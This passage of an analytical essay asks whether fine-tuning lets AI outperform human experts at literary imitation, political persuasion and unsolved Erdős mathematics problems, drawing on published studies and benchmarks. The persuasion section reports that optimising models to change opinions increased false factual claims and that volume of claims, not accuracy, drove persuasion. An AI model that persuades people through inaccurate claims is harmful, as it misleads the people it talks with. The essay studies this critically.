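This could mean that fine-tuning made GPT-4o a better writer, or that it removed a handicap. There is some evidence for a handicap. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those the detector scored as more artificial. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before tuning and almost none of it afterward. Post-training probably caused much of the assistants' peculiar style, so training on novels may have partly undone its effects. The benefit also did not clearly depend on how much an author had written, which would be surprising if the model were slowly acquiring a skill.

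However, the tuned models had trained on everything the author had published, while the prompted models and the human writers worked from 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. This difference could explain why tuning improved the match with the author's style more than it improved the perceived quality of the prose.

Two controls would help to separate these explanations. One is a base model given the same 20 excerpts, since it never acquired an assistant's habits. The other is a copy of GPT-4o tuned on a different good author. If its prose improved just as much, the particular author's books would matter less than losing the assistant's style. The published comparison also differs in more than tuning, because the prompted results cover three models and 50 authors, while the tuned results cover one model and 30 authors. Each tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the results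 for individual authors are uncertain.

This is fine-tuning by imitation, so the ceiling argument still applies, but the limit is now the prize-winning author's ability rather than the average internet user's. A model can imitate Han Kang better than a graduate student can without writing as well as she does. Readers never chose between the models' excerpts and the authors' own.

General readers thought the prompted models wrote better than the trained writers did, but the trained writers strongly disagreed. General readers also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.12 when judging the quality of the tuned excerpts, while the trained writers scored 0.67. General readers' 70% preference for the tuned models is good evidence of what readers might buy, but weaker evidence that the writing is better.

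### What persuasion training adds

Persuasion can be measured more objectively, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with almost 77,000 British adults and 19 language models. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show how the models compare with them, but it isolates the effect of training a model to persuade.

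The researchers tried two methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, both already tuned for conversation. The first was imitation, in which they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added 0.26 percentage points to the average change in opinion, too little to distinguish from zero. The second used a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points. With this method, the smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

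This is best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged, so the whole gain came from eliciting ability the model already had. Telling models to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be as persuasive as possible, produced about as large a gain, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The same selection method added only 0.63 points to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Developers' own post-training seems to matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, were 3.5 points apart.

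### Debaters and canvassers against AI

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), added human experts. People held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The experts included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The experts also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

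The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual persuader's estimated effect was reliably higher than the AI systems' average. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but these debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards.

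The AI systems were commercial assistants, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers prompted them to argue with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. They describe no further training for persuasion. The result is strong evidence that post-trained systems can beat experts at this task. Because the researchers tested no base model, it doesn't show how much of the systems' advantage came from post-training.

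A further test shows that the AI passed the human level mostly by sending far more text than a person can type. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Even then, its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so it needed more messages to have the same effect. Per message, the AI was probably no more persuasive than a good debater.

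### Persuasive is not the same as right

Persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. How strongly listeners felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how often the persuader's claims were false.

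Training for persuasion could therefore make a model less truthful without anyone intending it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the share was 12.5 points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the other version. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. They don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

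So a system can be superhuman at changing minds and still argue worse than an honest expert. The AI's effect on opinion was mostly temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

In a separate experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while one with a canvasser from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus around four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

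### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, no one has to decide whose preferences to trust, because a program can check a formal proof. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a benchmark based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026. To count as solved, a problem needs a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

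Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one by finding a counterexample and one by proving the statement. Each solution took about 15 hours. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of problems solved to five and the cost to over $220,000. Astra solved its original two problems on every attempt (six out of six and four out of four), so luck probably doesn't explain those results. It solved two of the others only once in three attempts. It failed on most of the remaining problems two to five times each, which is too few attempts to rule out that it could sometimes solve them.

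The scores may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. When another OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a theorem that the original could cite.

By 29 October, the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, but many came from one large release by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, announced results from a model it had not released to the public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that the results filled 722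 manuscripts in 372 groups and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Many of these results come with Lean proofs, which outsiders can check without trusting OpenAI. Mathematicians have to read the rest to check them. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts that had no Lean proof. It is harder to verify how the model found the results. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them.

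This comparison comes closest to Cunningham's fourth standard, the best person for each question. The solutions can't be copies of human answers, because the training data of every model Epoch AI has tested ended before anyone had solved the problems.

But experts may be able to solve a problem that none of them has solved yet. Many Erdős problems attracted little attention and turned out to be fairly easy once someone tried. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal, which makes it less likely that they were unsolved because of neglect, though the choice was still one mathematician's judgement. The results are good evidence that AI systems can now go beyond what experts have achieved on particular problems, but weaker evidence that a specialist who spent long enough on the same problem could not have produced the same reasoning.

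### How much of this is due to tuning

None of the mathematical results isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Astra solved two problems in the main test and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved none, but the models may differ in pre-training as well as post-training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could plausibly explain the improvement, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish its full training method or the base model.

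*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues that earlier demonstrations of AI solving open problems fell short of a systematic study. Its benchmark improves on them by giving every model the same problems and budget, but it still compares fully trained models. To measure what tuning adds, someone would have to save a copy of one model after each stage of training (pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) and run all the copies on the same problems. The base model would need a harness and many attempts, as in the experiments on agent tasks. At present, only the company that trained the model could do this.

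Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show where a system's advantage over people comes from. In persuasion, speed accounted for most of the advantage. In mathematics, breadth and repeated attempts probably also help. Epoch AI gives each model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, far more than anyone could read. A mathematician who spent one week on each of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model would need about 77 years.

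A system with these advantages could beat an expert without taking any step that the expert couldn't. Fine-tuning might then help mainly by making a model persistent and well organised enough to work for 15 hours without losing track of the task. That would still be a large practical gain, but the individual ideas would remain at a human level.

In persuasion, slowing the AI down was a simple way to test whether speed explained its advantage, and mathematics needs a similar test. Researchers could pay specialists to spend several months on a random selection of the problems that AI systems have solved, with the same papers and software but without seeing the solutions. Speed and breadth would be enough to explain the systems' success if the specialists solved most of the problems, but if they solved almost none, it would be much harder to argue that every step was within human reach.
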